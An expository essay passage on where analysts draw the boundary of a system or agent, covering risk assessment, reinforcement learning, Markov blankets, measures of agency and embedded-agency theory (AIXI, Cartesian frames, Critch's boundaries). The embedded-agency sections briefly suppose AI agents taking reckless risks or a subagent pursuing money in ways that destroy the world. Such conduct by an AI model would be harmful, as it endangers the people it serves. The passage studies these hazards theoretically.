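In practice, people limit the worst case by ruling out what seems too unlikely. The NRC glossary defines a *bounding analysis*, the most pessimistic kind it lists, by the worst "credible" outcome. It also notes that choosing which accidents a plant must withstand involves "implied, but unquantified, elements of probability". A designer who builds for a six-metre wave has judged that a seven-metre wave is not worth building for, even if the paperwork gives no probability. It would be better to write down a rough probability for the seven-metre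 wave, so that others could challenge the figure when new evidence arrives.

Assumptions can also be more or less pessimistic. In what the glossary calls a *conservative analysis*, the analyst might give an operator's mistake a probability that is unlikely to be too low, while a bounding analysis would assume that the mistake always happens. If the risk is acceptable even under that assumption, nobody needs to spend months estimating how often operators make the mistake. If it is not, the analyst needs better information before concluding that the plant is dangerous.

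### Choosing a treatment

A single assessment can use all four treatments, since it usually has to support several decisions.

| Decision | Suitable treatment | What the analyst should disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two pumps to buy for the same site | leave the environment out | what is missing, and whether any of it would affect one pump more than the other |
| What a specification or an operating limit should say | fix the conditions | the limits, who checks them, and what happens beyond them |
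| Where to build, or which improvement to pay for | assign probabilities | where each probability came from, how wrong it could be, and which failures are assumed independent |
| Which states of the system to prevent | assume the worst | how bad an environment the analyst considered, and who set that limit |

Analysts often leave the environment out without noticing, which makes this the hardest treatment to disclose. They can check for it by asking, for every pair of parts that back each other up, what single event outside the system could stop both. At the plant with two generators, this check takes a few minutes and identifies the flood as such an event.

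A record of operating conditions is of little use if nobody reads it. Whoever sells or lends software should pass on its limits with the code, and whoever reuses it should compare those limits with the new surroundings. Somebody also needs the authority to shut down or strengthen a fixed plant when its surroundings change.

The right treatment can also depend on who will use the assessment. An insurer that covers dozens of plants can reasonably work with averages, because it sets its premiums by them and spreads its losses over many sites. A family in the city lives near only one plant, and even if they accept that the wind seldom blows their way, they may still want to know whether they could get out in time on a day when it did.

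## Is the edge of an agent a fact or a choice of description?

Power plants and airports have no obvious edge, so analysts have to choose one. Agents seem to have an obvious edge, since most people would say that a sculptor is whatever lies inside the sculptor's skin.

In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby called the line between an organism and its environment "partly conceptual, and to that extent arbitrary". He accepted that there is a unique and obvious anatomical line, but thought it becomes vague when we ask what each part does. We can count a sculptor's chisel, or the bones in the sculptor's arm, as part of the mechanism that shapes the marble or as part of the material that the sculptor's nervous system has to control. A child has to learn to chew bread without biting its tongue, so for the child's brain the tongue is as much a part of the environment as the bread.

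This did not harm his predictions, because he used "system" to mean the organism and its environment together. In his account of a cyclist, the angle at which the rider leans can be counted as part of either the rider or the rider's environment. The prediction of whether the bicycle falls over is the same either way, as long as the angle is included somewhere. The edge matters more for claims about the agent alone, such as how well it is doing, what its goals are, or whether it is an agent at all.

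### The limit of absolute control

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn as much reward as possible, where reward is a number that measures success. Whoever sets up the problem has to decide what counts as the agent. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook, Sutton and Barto give the rule that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. By this rule, a robot's motors, joints and sensors should usually count as environment, and so should a person's muscles and skeleton.

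Sutton and Barto's rule can give the opposite result from the control criterion, although the two sound alike. Suppose a company wants to prevent injuries from a warehouse robot arm. By the control criterion, the arm's motors are inside the system because the company can repair or replace them. By Sutton and Barto's rule, they are outside the agent because the program can only send them a voltage, and a worn motor may respond late or stick. Their rule depends on what the agent can control completely, whereas the control criterion depends on what an operator can control to some degree. Sutton and Barto add in a footnote that engineers would call their agent a controller and their environment the controlled system, or *plant*. The plant is therefore outside the agent, even though the safety engineer counts it as part of the system.

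Each rule suits its purpose. The company needs a list of what it could change to make the arm safer. The program must learn how the motors behave, which it could not do if its designers had assumed that the arm always goes where the program sends it. Sutton and Barto also put the calculation of the reward outside the agent, even when it happens inside the robot's body, because the reward defines the task and an agent that could set it at will would have nothing to learn.

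We can't use the rule to find an agent from scratch, because we have to know what the agent is before we can ask what it can change. According to Sutton and Barto, the boundary is settled in practice once someone has chosen the states, actions and rewards. In their example of driving, the driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and steering wheel, turning forces on the tyres, muscle twitches, or decisions about where to go. They ask whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these, and leave the question as an exercise.

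Where we draw the edge of an agent can change how good the agent appears to be. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) points out that a step that processes raw data can count as part of the agent or part of its environment, and that this choice affects the *optimal value*, the most reward any agent could expect to earn. Suppose a robot sorts equal numbers of glass bottles and steel cans and earns one point for each item it puts in the right bin. A faulty filter blurs the camera's image until bottles and cans look alike, so the robot gets half of them right.

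If the filter is part of the agent, the agent receives a sharp image, and the best possible agent would earn 1 point per item, while this one earns 0.5. If the filter is part of the environment, no agent could average more than 0.5, so this one is already optimal. The robot breaks the same bottles either way. Whether "the agent performed optimally" in an accident therefore depends on whether the filter is counted as part of the agent.

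An agent's boundary may also move with practice. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can change as an agent's control and understanding grow. For example, an apprentice sculptor has to watch what the chisel does, which a master no longer needs to do.

### Markov blankets and the case for a real edge

A living cell makes its own membrane, so it has an edge before anyone chooses one. Events outside the cell can affect the chemistry inside only through that membrane. People who think agents have real edges have looked for a mathematical property that would pick out such boundaries, and the best-known candidate is the Markov blanket.

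The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the idea in 1988 as a tool for reasoning under uncertainty. The *Markov blanket* of a variable is a set of other variables that shields it from all the rest. Once we know the values of the variables in the blanket, nothing else on the list tells us anything more about the one inside. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, explain it with a burglar alarm, where each arrow runs from a cause to an effect:

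- burglar → movement ← cat
- movement → alarm ← power surge
- alarm → Gloria's call
- alarm → John's call ← John's tinnitus

The alarm responds to movement, which may come from a burglar or a neighbour's cat, but a power surge can also set it off. Gloria and John have promised to phone if they hear it. John has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent.

The blanket around "movement" contains its two causes, its effect (the alarm) and the other cause of that effect (the power surge). Surges have nothing to do with cats or burglars, but once we know the alarm sounded, whether there was a surge affects how likely it is that something moved. Suppose that movement and surges each occur on 10 per cent of nights, independently, and that the alarm sounds whenever either occurs. It then sounds on 19 per cent of nights, and when it does, the chance that something moved is 10/19, or about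 53 per cent. That chance rises to 100 per cent if we learn there was no surge and falls to 10 per cent if we learn there was one. The phone calls are outside the blanket because they are only evidence about the alarm, and we already know whether it sounded.

The neuroscientist Karl Friston gave Markov blankets a larger role. According to his *free energy principle*, any self-organising system must minimise a quantity called variational free energy to keep its exchanges with its environment adaptive. Friston uses a Markov blanket to mark where such a system ends. His blanket consists of sensory states, through which the environment affects the system's interior, and active states, through which the interior affects the environment. Other researchers have since applied blankets to the boundaries of minds, societies and the planet's climate. If they are right, the sculptor's edge is a fact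 about which variables depend on which, and anyone with enough data could discover it.

Bruineberg and colleagues object that this treats a property of a model as a property of the thing modelled. They call the original tool a "Pearl blanket" and the supposed physical boundary a "Friston blanket". A scientist can use a graph to draw conclusions about an organism without claiming that the organism has a blanket, just as the householder can use the alarm graph to decide whether to call the police. To say where the organism ends, the scientist has to add philosophical premises, which do not follow from the success of the mathematics. In a preprint of the same paper, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020) wrote that Pearl blankets have empirical support but can support few philosophical conclusions, while Friston blankets can support such conclusions but need strong assumptions.

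The alarm example shows why the extra premises matter. Every variable in the graph has a Markov blanket, even John's tinnitus, which nobody thinks is an agent. Its blanket consists of the alarm and John's call. The blanket also depends on the list of variables. If an analyst who doesn't know about the alarm records only the other seven variables, Gloria's call becomes part of the blanket around "movement", although nothing in the house has changed.

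But the analyst cannot put just anything in the blanket. If John could see the movement from his window, his call would be evidence of it even after we knew about the alarm, and a graph without an arrow from the movement to his call would be wrong.

Several commentaries published with the article responded to the distinction. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, found it helpful but argued that a sharp split hides a continuum, from blankets as mere tools to blankets as real things. That is plausible, and a cell membrane is probably nearer the real end than the edge of "society" is. But anyone who claims that a particular blanket is the edge of a mind still has to show where on the continuum it falls. By contrast, *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that even if we accept Friston blankets, they do not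 do what supporters of the free energy principle want.

Spector and Graham (2022) complained that the free energy principle, as the article presents it, does not identify the large-scale or small-scale variables needed to understand how a brain works. This seems the most damaging point for the question of where an agent ends, because nobody can look for a Markov blanket until someone has supplied a list of variables.

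### A measure of autonomy

It is also possible to take a boundary as given and ask whether what is inside it behaves like an agent. Bertschinger and his colleagues, who also defined informational closure, proposed in *Autonomy* (2008) to measure how far a system determines its own next state:

I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ | history of E)

The expression measures how much the present state of the system S helps us predict its next state when we already know what the environment E has done. An ideal weathervane scores zero, because the wind alone determines where it points. A lamp that an internal timer toggles at every step scores 1 bit, the maximum for a system with two states, if it is equally likely to have started on or off.

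A system can score high without having a goal. Suppose a switch rusted solid before the records began and is equally likely to be stuck on or off. Its present state predicts its next state perfectly, and nothing in the recorded history of its surroundings predicts it, so the switch also scores 1 bit. The short research report *Autonomy* (Bertschinger, 2009) describes a close relationship between autonomy and memory, and the rusted switch has memory in the sense that it keeps its state.

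The formula also needs changing if the system controls its environment, because the environment's history then largely reflects what the system did. For a system in full control, Ay, Bertschinger and colleagues recommended in a working paper leaving that history out and using I(Sₜ₊₁; Sₜ).

The difficulty appears with two lamps that are always both on or both off and that change at every step. One has a timer and the other copies it. The first formula gives each lamp a score of zero, because the other lamp reveals its state, while the second gives each lamp 1 bit. Zero is right for the copy and 1 bit is right for the lamp with the timer, but their records are identical, so someone has to inspect the wiring before choosing a formula. Ay and colleagues wrote that such cases call into question the "seemingly innocent system-environment distinction" they had started from.

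### Would it act differently?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents, roughly, as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would charge a different price if it knew that its customers responded differently.

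Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can head left or right, but there is ice on the floor, so it ends up where it was heading with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

An experimenter can change the ice or the cheese and give the mouse enough trials to learn about the change.

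| Chance of ending up where it heads | Chance the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

If the mouse heads right under the first set of conditions and left under the other two, it is adapting to the effects of its actions. The experimenter can also identify the mouse's goal. The mouse would stop adapting to the ice if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, so the cheese is the goal and its position is only a means of getting it.

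Whether a system counts as an agent depends on how much of its history we include. If somebody replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat by itself is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished program's policy no longer changes.

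The verdict also depends on the list of variables. Kenton and colleagues describe three people who study how a thermometer came to be made, each with a different list.

| Variables on the list | What the test identifies as the decision | What it identifies as the goal |
|---|---|---|
| blueprint, thermometer, correct reading | the blueprint | a correct reading |
| thermometer, correct reading | the thermometer | a correct reading |
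| blueprint, thermometer | the blueprint | the thermometer |

None of these is absurd, since people did design a blueprint, make a thermometer and want correct readings. Kenton and colleagues conclude that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on the frame, meaning the choice of variables. The test does not determine that choice, but they advise researchers to pick variables they care about and know how to measure and change.

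Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies agents correctly under five assumptions, one of which is that agents always choose the best available policy. It can go wrong when the assumptions fail. If a person and a helpful robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure counts them as one agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error to fix, but someone who considers a chisel part of the sculptor using it might accept the result.

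The procedure works on models that represent both events, such as which way the mouse turns, and the rules behind them, such as how the mouse decides. Another objection, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), is that the procedure finds an agent in a model that represents the rules but none in a model that omits them, although the two are essentially the same causal model. The paper recommends a continuous measure that works on ordinary causal models. This removes the arbitrary choice of whether to represent the rules, but someone still has to choose which variables to include.

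Although the list of variables is a choice, not every description is correct. In a common design for learning programs, one part, the *critic*, predicts how much reward each possible action would bring, and another part, the *actor*, chooses actions based on those predictions. With a detailed list of variables, the test finds two agents, and with a shorter list it finds one agent that acts to obtain reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. But they reject a third, which treats only the critic as an agent, because it implies that the system as a whole is not trying to influence the reward, when in practice it is.

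### Is agency relative to a frame?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) extend this relativity to everything that makes something an agent. They start from a definition that comes largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his co-authors: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue it. Abel and colleagues argue that judging whether a system has these four properties requires, for each, a prior commitment that the system itself does not determine. They call the four commitments a *reference frame*.

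Abel and colleagues claim that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. They cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may or may not count as part of the person. The claim seems true but fairly harmless, since the person with the stick and the person without it are different things, and it would be odd if every statement about one were also true of the other. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and say that their argument does not rest on boundaries alone.

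Whether a system is the source of its own actions depends on which variables the analyst includes. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. An analyst who left out the ball might conclude that the wall fell by itself, but would be unable to predict when the next wall will fall, which is a reason to include the ball.

The case for a choice of description is strongest for goals, because we can describe any behaviour as the pursuit of some goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees "wants" 20 degrees, or that a rock "wants" to roll downhill. In the mathematical version of this problem, every outcome earns a reward of zero, so every action is equally good and any behaviour is consistent with that reward. To rule out such goals we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple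 explanations or the philosopher Daniel Dennett's suggestion that we ask how useful it is to describe the system as having a goal. Still, a preference for useful descriptions gives us a reason to reject the zero reward, because a reward of zero doesn't help us predict whether a mouse will turn left.

The frames for adaptation look more like different meanings of the word. A working thermostat adapts in the sense that it changes its output when the room gets colder, but not in the sense of changing its rule, which stays the same all winter. Two people who disagree about whether it adapts can settle the matter by saying which sense they mean.

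Even if all four properties depend on the frame, whether a particular system is an agent may not. Suppose that in one frame a rolling rock has a goal but is not the source of its motion, and in another it is the source but has no goal. Both properties vary, but the rock is not an agent in either frame. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they give neither a precise definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their conclusion. Their argument supports stating the frame when calling something an agent, but it does not show that a rock is an agent in some reasonable frame.

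They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which could mean that the system alone does not determine it or that there is no reason to prefer one frame to another. Their examples support the first meaning. They cast doubt on the second when they suggest that researchers might choose a frame by how well it predicts or explains.

### The comparison with velocity

In physics, velocity depends on the frame of reference. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train travelling at 30, the passenger's velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Neither figure is a matter of opinion, and it would be wrong to give 31 relative to the train. Adding or subtracting the train's velocity converts one figure to the other. *Towards a Generalized Theory of Observers* (2025) describes objectivity in physics in much this way. A statement is objective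 if it holds for every observer, or if we know exactly how to translate it from one observer to another.

Agency resembles velocity in that it depends on a choice of description, but everyone who makes the same choice should get the same answer. If we mean the thermostat on the wall and not its designers, it fails Kenton and colleagues' test whoever runs the experiment. Similarly, the sorting robot is optimal if the filter is part of its environment and not optimal if the filter is part of the agent, and both statements are correct.

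Kenton and colleagues provide only a small part of the translation rule. If a model leaves out an agent's goal but includes the goal's immediate causes, the test identifies those causes as goals. If it leaves out a decision, the decision's immediate effects can take its place. The thermometer table follows this pattern. But no known formula converts the verdict on a thermostat alone into the verdict on a thermostat with its designers. The passenger has to be measured only once, but someone has to find out separately how the designers would have responded.

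Many facts do not depend on the choice of frame. If people had measured temperature on another scale, the makers of the thermometer would have produced a different one, and this is true whether or not anybody lists the scale as a variable. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (Evans, 2025) discusses a similar view about causes. On this view, agents divide the world into causes and effects partly according to what they can know and where they can intervene, but the division also reflects facts about what would happen, which are the same in every frame.

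Comparing agency to velocity makes agency look more arbitrary than it is. The train and the platform are equally good frames for the laws of motion, as long as the train moves steadily, but some frames for agency are better than others. A model that includes the wrecking ball predicts more than one that leaves it out. The remaining choice is mostly how much to include, such as whether to consider the thermostat together with its designers. That depends on whether we want to know what the device will do tonight or how its makers would respond to a new kind of heater.

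Some researchers would prefer a theory that depends less on who is describing the system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) argues that explaining how a system initiates its own actions is more promising than asking whether it is useful to describe the system as having goals. If such a theory could identify agents before anyone chose a list of variables, it would seriously challenge Abel and colleagues. However, the paper also divides agency into levels and accepts that researchers may disagree about which level counts as agency.

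*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) is closer to the comparison with velocity. Its claims about agents are relative to stated choices, including what counts as outside the system and how far ahead to look. It compares systems only when those choices match, and it denies that this makes agency an "arbitrary observer effect". Matching the choices would at least prevent some unfair comparisons, such as one between a thermostat judged together with its designers and a mouse judged without the evolution that produced it.

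## Agents that are part of their own environment

In the standard mathematical theory of ideal agents, the agent stands outside the world it acts on. The two interact only through the agent's actions and the observations and rewards it receives, so nothing in the world can change the agent itself. This works well enough for a chess program, but less well for a warehouse robot whose computer is on a shelf in the same warehouse, where the robot could drive into it.

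An *embedded agent* is part of the world it acts on and reasons about. Theorists who try to describe such an agent cannot simply assume a boundary between it and its environment, though in most of their proposals somebody still has to choose the boundary.

### A player outside the game

The clearest example of the standard theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent, and no computer can run it. At each step it considers every program that its environment could be, discards those that disagree with what it has seen, and gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward up to some final step m. In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give, its action at step k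 is

aₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ 2^(−ℓ(q))

Each "max" is over AIXI's possible actions at one step, and the Σ after it sums over the observations and rewards that might follow. The last Σ sums over the programs q that would produce exactly those observations and rewards in response to AIXI's actions.

Suppose that only two programs are left, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns the shorter one four times the probability. If the shorter program rewards pressing the left button and the longer one rewards pressing the right one, AIXI presses left. If no reward comes, it discards the shorter program and presses right from then on.

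The boundary is built into AIXI's notation. A program q reads AIXI's actions and produces observations and rewards, but it cannot change a "max", which represents AIXI choosing the best action. AIXI therefore expects to still be choosing the best action at step m, whatever happens. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and body are separate substances. If AIXI drove the warehouse robot, it might learn to expect no reward after certain collisions, but it could not represent the possibility that a collision would end its own thinking. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, warned that an agent may tend to take large risks if it does not recognise that something outside it could alter its computer or memory.

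AIXI is also more powerful than any environment it can model, since it is uncomputable and its list contains only computable environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that if one AIXI's environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is not on the first one's list.

### Inside the world

Demski and Garrabrant, who wrote as researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), compare two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold every possible game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no clear input and output channels, is smaller than her world, can reason about and alter herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant stress that the difficulties Emmy faces are entangled.

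The first problem is that Emmy is smaller than the world that contains her. If her memory holds 10 bits and the whole world, including her memory, holds 20, then whatever she remembers is compatible with 1,024 different arrangements of everything else. She cannot store even one complete description of her world, let alone a list of candidates that includes the true one. Engineers work with incomplete models all the time, but the proofs that AIXI does well depend on the true description being on its list, so they don't apply to Emmy.

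*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) defines an agent as an automaton inside the environment, with parts of the environment's state serving as its input, output and internal memory. Under this definition, the size of the memory limits what the agent can remember and compute. To apply the definition, someone has to say which part of the environment is the memory.

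Emmy can also improve herself, but she has to be sure that the improved Emmy, who will be cleverer, will still want the same things. Her parts can also work against her. If she wants to save the world and sets up part of herself to raise money for it, that part might propose plans that make a lot of money but destroy the world. Alexei never has this problem because he can treat himself as indivisible.

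The strangest difficulty concerns choice. Offer an agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and suppose that it cares only about money. Alexei compares the two results and takes the $10. Emmy's choice is a fact about the world she is reasoning about, and if she knows herself well she may already know what it will be. If she is certain to take the $10, the probability that she takes the $5 is zero, and the usual formula for what to expect if she took it fails:

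P(result given $5) = P(result and $5) / P($5) = 0/0

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that uses proofs to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and wrongly takes the $5. The agent searches for a proof of any statement of the form "if I take the $5 I get x, and if I take the $10 I get y", where x is more than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. It gets whichever bill it takes. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get $0".

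1. Suppose that P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The agent then gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so the second half of P is true as well.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this much about itself.
5. According to a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

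So P does have a proof, and an agent that searches for long enough takes the $5. More thinking makes the mistake more likely.

A programmer would probably fix this by running the world's program twice, once with "$5" as the agent's output and once with "$10", and ignoring whatever the agent knows about itself. This restores the boundary between the agent and its environment, and it works here because the agent's output enters this world at a single, labelled place.

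It is harder to put back when the world contains a copy of the agent. Suppose that two robots in separate rooms run the same program, and each can either keep £1 or give the other £3. This is what one of them ends up with:

| | The other keeps | The other gives |
|---|---|---|
| **This robot keeps** | £1 | £4 |
| **This robot gives** | £0 | £3 |

If the robot counts only its own body as itself, keeping earns £1 more than giving, whatever the other copy does. If it counts both copies as itself, they always do the same thing, so giving earns £3 instead of £1. Demski and Garrabrant say that the best action depends on how you draw the boundary around "yourself". In the cyclist and chisel examples, the choice of boundary hardly mattered.

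### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring removed the boundary in two stages. They first moved the agent's program and memory into the environment. At each step the agent proposes its own next version, and the environment can accept the proposal, corrupt it or delete the agent. In this setting, no learning agent does as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run, because for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. They studied the memory separately in a companion paper, *Memory issues of intelligent agents* (2012).

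They then had the environment run the agent's program too, which leaves

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

Here πₜ is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at time t, and the sum is over everything it might contain. ρ is the probability that the environment produces those contents, u is a score for the history so far, γₜ is the weight given to step t, and V is the expected total from then on. The formula no longer contains actions or observations, and the only thing left to choose is the initial program, π₁, which the programmers choose.

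One example is a cellular automaton, a grid in which simple rules determine how each cell changes. The agent starts as a square of cells. Some pattern inside the square is its "heart", and the score is 1 while the heart survives. Small moving patterns called gliders drift in from outside and can destroy the heart, so the best starting square is one that will develop ways to avoid them.

The agent may also drift away from its original cells. Orseau and Ring write that the boundary between agent and environment "may quickly blur or disappear", and that πₜ is then only a window onto the part of the world that the score depends on. They list where the boundary lies among the questions that people can now ask formally, but do not answer it. Somebody still has to choose the starting square and the window. They mention that the score could instead count the live cells in the entire grid. Two programmers,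 one using that score and the other scoring the heart, could watch the same run and disagree about how well the agent had done.

Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Their complaint is fair, because an equation that applies to any pattern in any world gives a designer very little guidance. Orseau and Ring admit that they lack insight into ρ, the term that represents the universe we live in.

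### Frames with an umbrella

Garrabrant later tried something less drastic, which was to keep the boundary but treat it as one of many that people could draw. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, start with a set W of possible worlds. A *Cartesian frame* over W consists of a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair:

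· : A × E → W

In a talk of the same name, Garrabrant (2020) used the example of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a day when it may rain. The two choices and two weather outcomes give four possible worlds.

| Walker as agent | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| **Umbrella** | dry, umbrella up | dry, umbrella unused |
| **No umbrella** | wet | dry, no umbrella |

The agent can *ensure* something if it is true all the way along some row, and *prevent* it if it is false all the way along some row. To *control* it, the agent must be able to do both. The walker controls whether she has an umbrella, but not whether she stays dry. She can ensure that she stays dry by taking the umbrella, but she cannot prevent it, because without the umbrella she gets wet only if it rains.

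Garrabrant defines observation by what it lets an agent do. The walker can observe the rain if, for any two of her options, she has a third that matches the first when it rains and the second when it does not. She cannot in this table, because it has no row for "umbrella only if it rains". If she could look out of the window before leaving, the table would gain rows for "umbrella only if it rains" and "umbrella only if it is sunny", and she could then observe the rain.

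To form the *dual* frame, we swap the roles of agent and environment, which turns the rows into columns.

| Weather as agent | Umbrella | No umbrella |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | dry, umbrella up | wet |
| **Sun** | dry, umbrella unused | dry, no umbrella |

The weather is now the agent and controls whether there is rain or sun. It can ensure that the walker stays dry by choosing sun, but it cannot ensure that she gets wet, because she may have brought her umbrella. The four worlds are the same as before, and nothing in the mathematics marks the walker as the real agent.

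Another example shows how strict this notion of control is. Garrabrant adds a third column in which a meteor strikes before the walker is born. Every row now contains the meteor world, so the walker can no longer ensure that she has an umbrella, and she controls nothing at all. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes an operation for assuming that there is no meteor, which restores her control, but the theory does not specify when that assumption is safe.

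### Which frame?

Garrabrant describes a frame as a way of dividing up the world, not as one of its basic features. He notes that many frames fit the same set of worlds, and he did not set out to pick one. In the Alignment Newsletter, the AI researcher Rohin Shah gives the example of a sports team, where either the whole team or a single player can validly be treated as the agent. If the player is the agent, her teammates are part of her environment.

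Shah also works through a frame in which the Earth's atmosphere is the agent and "chooses" whether to trap sunlight, though he says that people should not model it this way. He is surely right, but his reason has to come from outside the formalism, since the atmosphere meets every condition in the definition. The definition assumes free choice, so, as Shah warns, nobody should expect to use it to find the agents inside a neural network.

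The theory provides a way to compare frames. A *morphism* from one frame to another is a pair of translations, one for the agents' options and one for the environments', that always lead to the same world. If there is a morphism from frame C to frame D, then D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The walker who can see the weather can do anything the walker who cannot see it can do, so there is a morphism from the second walker's frame to the first's, but not in the other direction. There is no morphism either way between the walker who cannot see the weather and the weather itself, so neither is at least as strong as the other.

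This ordering does not determine which frame to use, and always choosing the strongest agent would be a bad rule. If we combine the walker and the weather into one agent, that agent controls everything in the table, but this does not help someone decide whether to take an umbrella.

In the two-robot case, the whole problem is choosing the frame. One proposal, functional decision theory, is that an agent should choose as though it were setting the output of every copy of its program, which puts both robots inside the boundary. Andrew Critch objects in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that this only moves the problem from physical space to the space of possible programs. Someone still has to decide how similar two programs must be to count as the same one.

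### Boundaries that living things maintain

Critch, who published that essay in 2022, thinks some boundaries are more than a way of describing things, because living and social systems maintain them. His examples include cell membranes, fences around yards and national borders. He defines a living system as a part of the world with an interior and a boundary that approximately separates the interior from everything else. Like Friston's blanket, the boundary has separate features for influence going in, which Critch calls passive, and influence going out, which he calls active. The interior and the boundary together make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

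Without the last condition, this would be an approximate Markov blanket, which even John's tinnitus had. The condition gives us a reason to prefer the walker to the weather. She eats, heals and keeps out of the traffic, and if she stopped, she would soon cease to be a separate thing. The weather does nothing similar to keep itself apart from her.

Critch measures how well a boundary works by how much information gets past it. In one step, the *infiltration* is

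I(Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁ ; Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

where V is the interior, A the active features, P the passive features and E the environment. This is close to the formula for informational closure, except that it leaves out the next state of the passive features, which are supposed to respond to the environment. If a hormone reaches a cell by docking with a receptor on its membrane, that is not infiltration. An X-ray that passes straight through the membrane and breaks the cell's DNA is. *Exfiltration* is the corresponding leak from the inside outwards.

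Critch also distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, material crosses both boundaries, but each organism has opened its own. Similarly, an ambulance let in through an airport's gate crosses the airport's boundary without violating it, whereas a lorry that drives through the fence violates it. An accident investigator would want to distinguish the two, which takes more than a list of what came through.

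The definition is incomplete as a way of finding boundaries. As with informational closure, someone must propose a division of the world and decide how much leakage to allow. Critch leaves open whether to average the leakage over time or take the maximum, but neither method would have detected the rare link between the two bits, because the measured flow was equally small at every step. The definition may rule out many frames, but the walker, each of her cells and perhaps the town she lives in could all satisfy it at once.

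Nave (2022) raises a biological objection in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, a commentary on Bruineberg and colleagues' article. Nave argues that living systems continually destroy and rebuild their boundaries, so organisms do not have stable Markov blankets. Critch has a partial answer, because his variables need not correspond to distinct regions of space, and a membrane can keep doing its job while its molecules are replaced. But then "the membrane" has to mean whatever is doing that job at the moment, and an observer needs some way to recognise it.

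The definition also leaves out much of what accident analysts study. A pressure tank, for example, does not maintain its own boundary, although the company that owns it may maintain both the tank and itself.

### Putting the agent's actions in the same sequence

Every program on AIXI's list takes the agent's actions as given and predicts only the percepts (observations and rewards) that the agent receives. Wyeth and Hutter examined the most direct alternative, which they call *joint AIXI*. Its programs generate the whole history of alternating actions and percepts as a single sequence, so a model of the world must also account for the agent's actions.

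This change removes a guarantee even in a very simple environment. Suppose a lamp lights exactly when the agent presses a button. The ordinary AIXI's list includes the short program "repeat the action", which is never wrong and so never loses its weight. Joint AIXI also ranks programs by how well they predict the button presses, so a program can rank well even if it predicts the lamp badly. Wyeth and Hutter show that, for some sequence of presses, the probability joint AIXI gives to the lamp following the button never converges to 1, and the probability it gives to the lamp's whole record shrinks towards zero.

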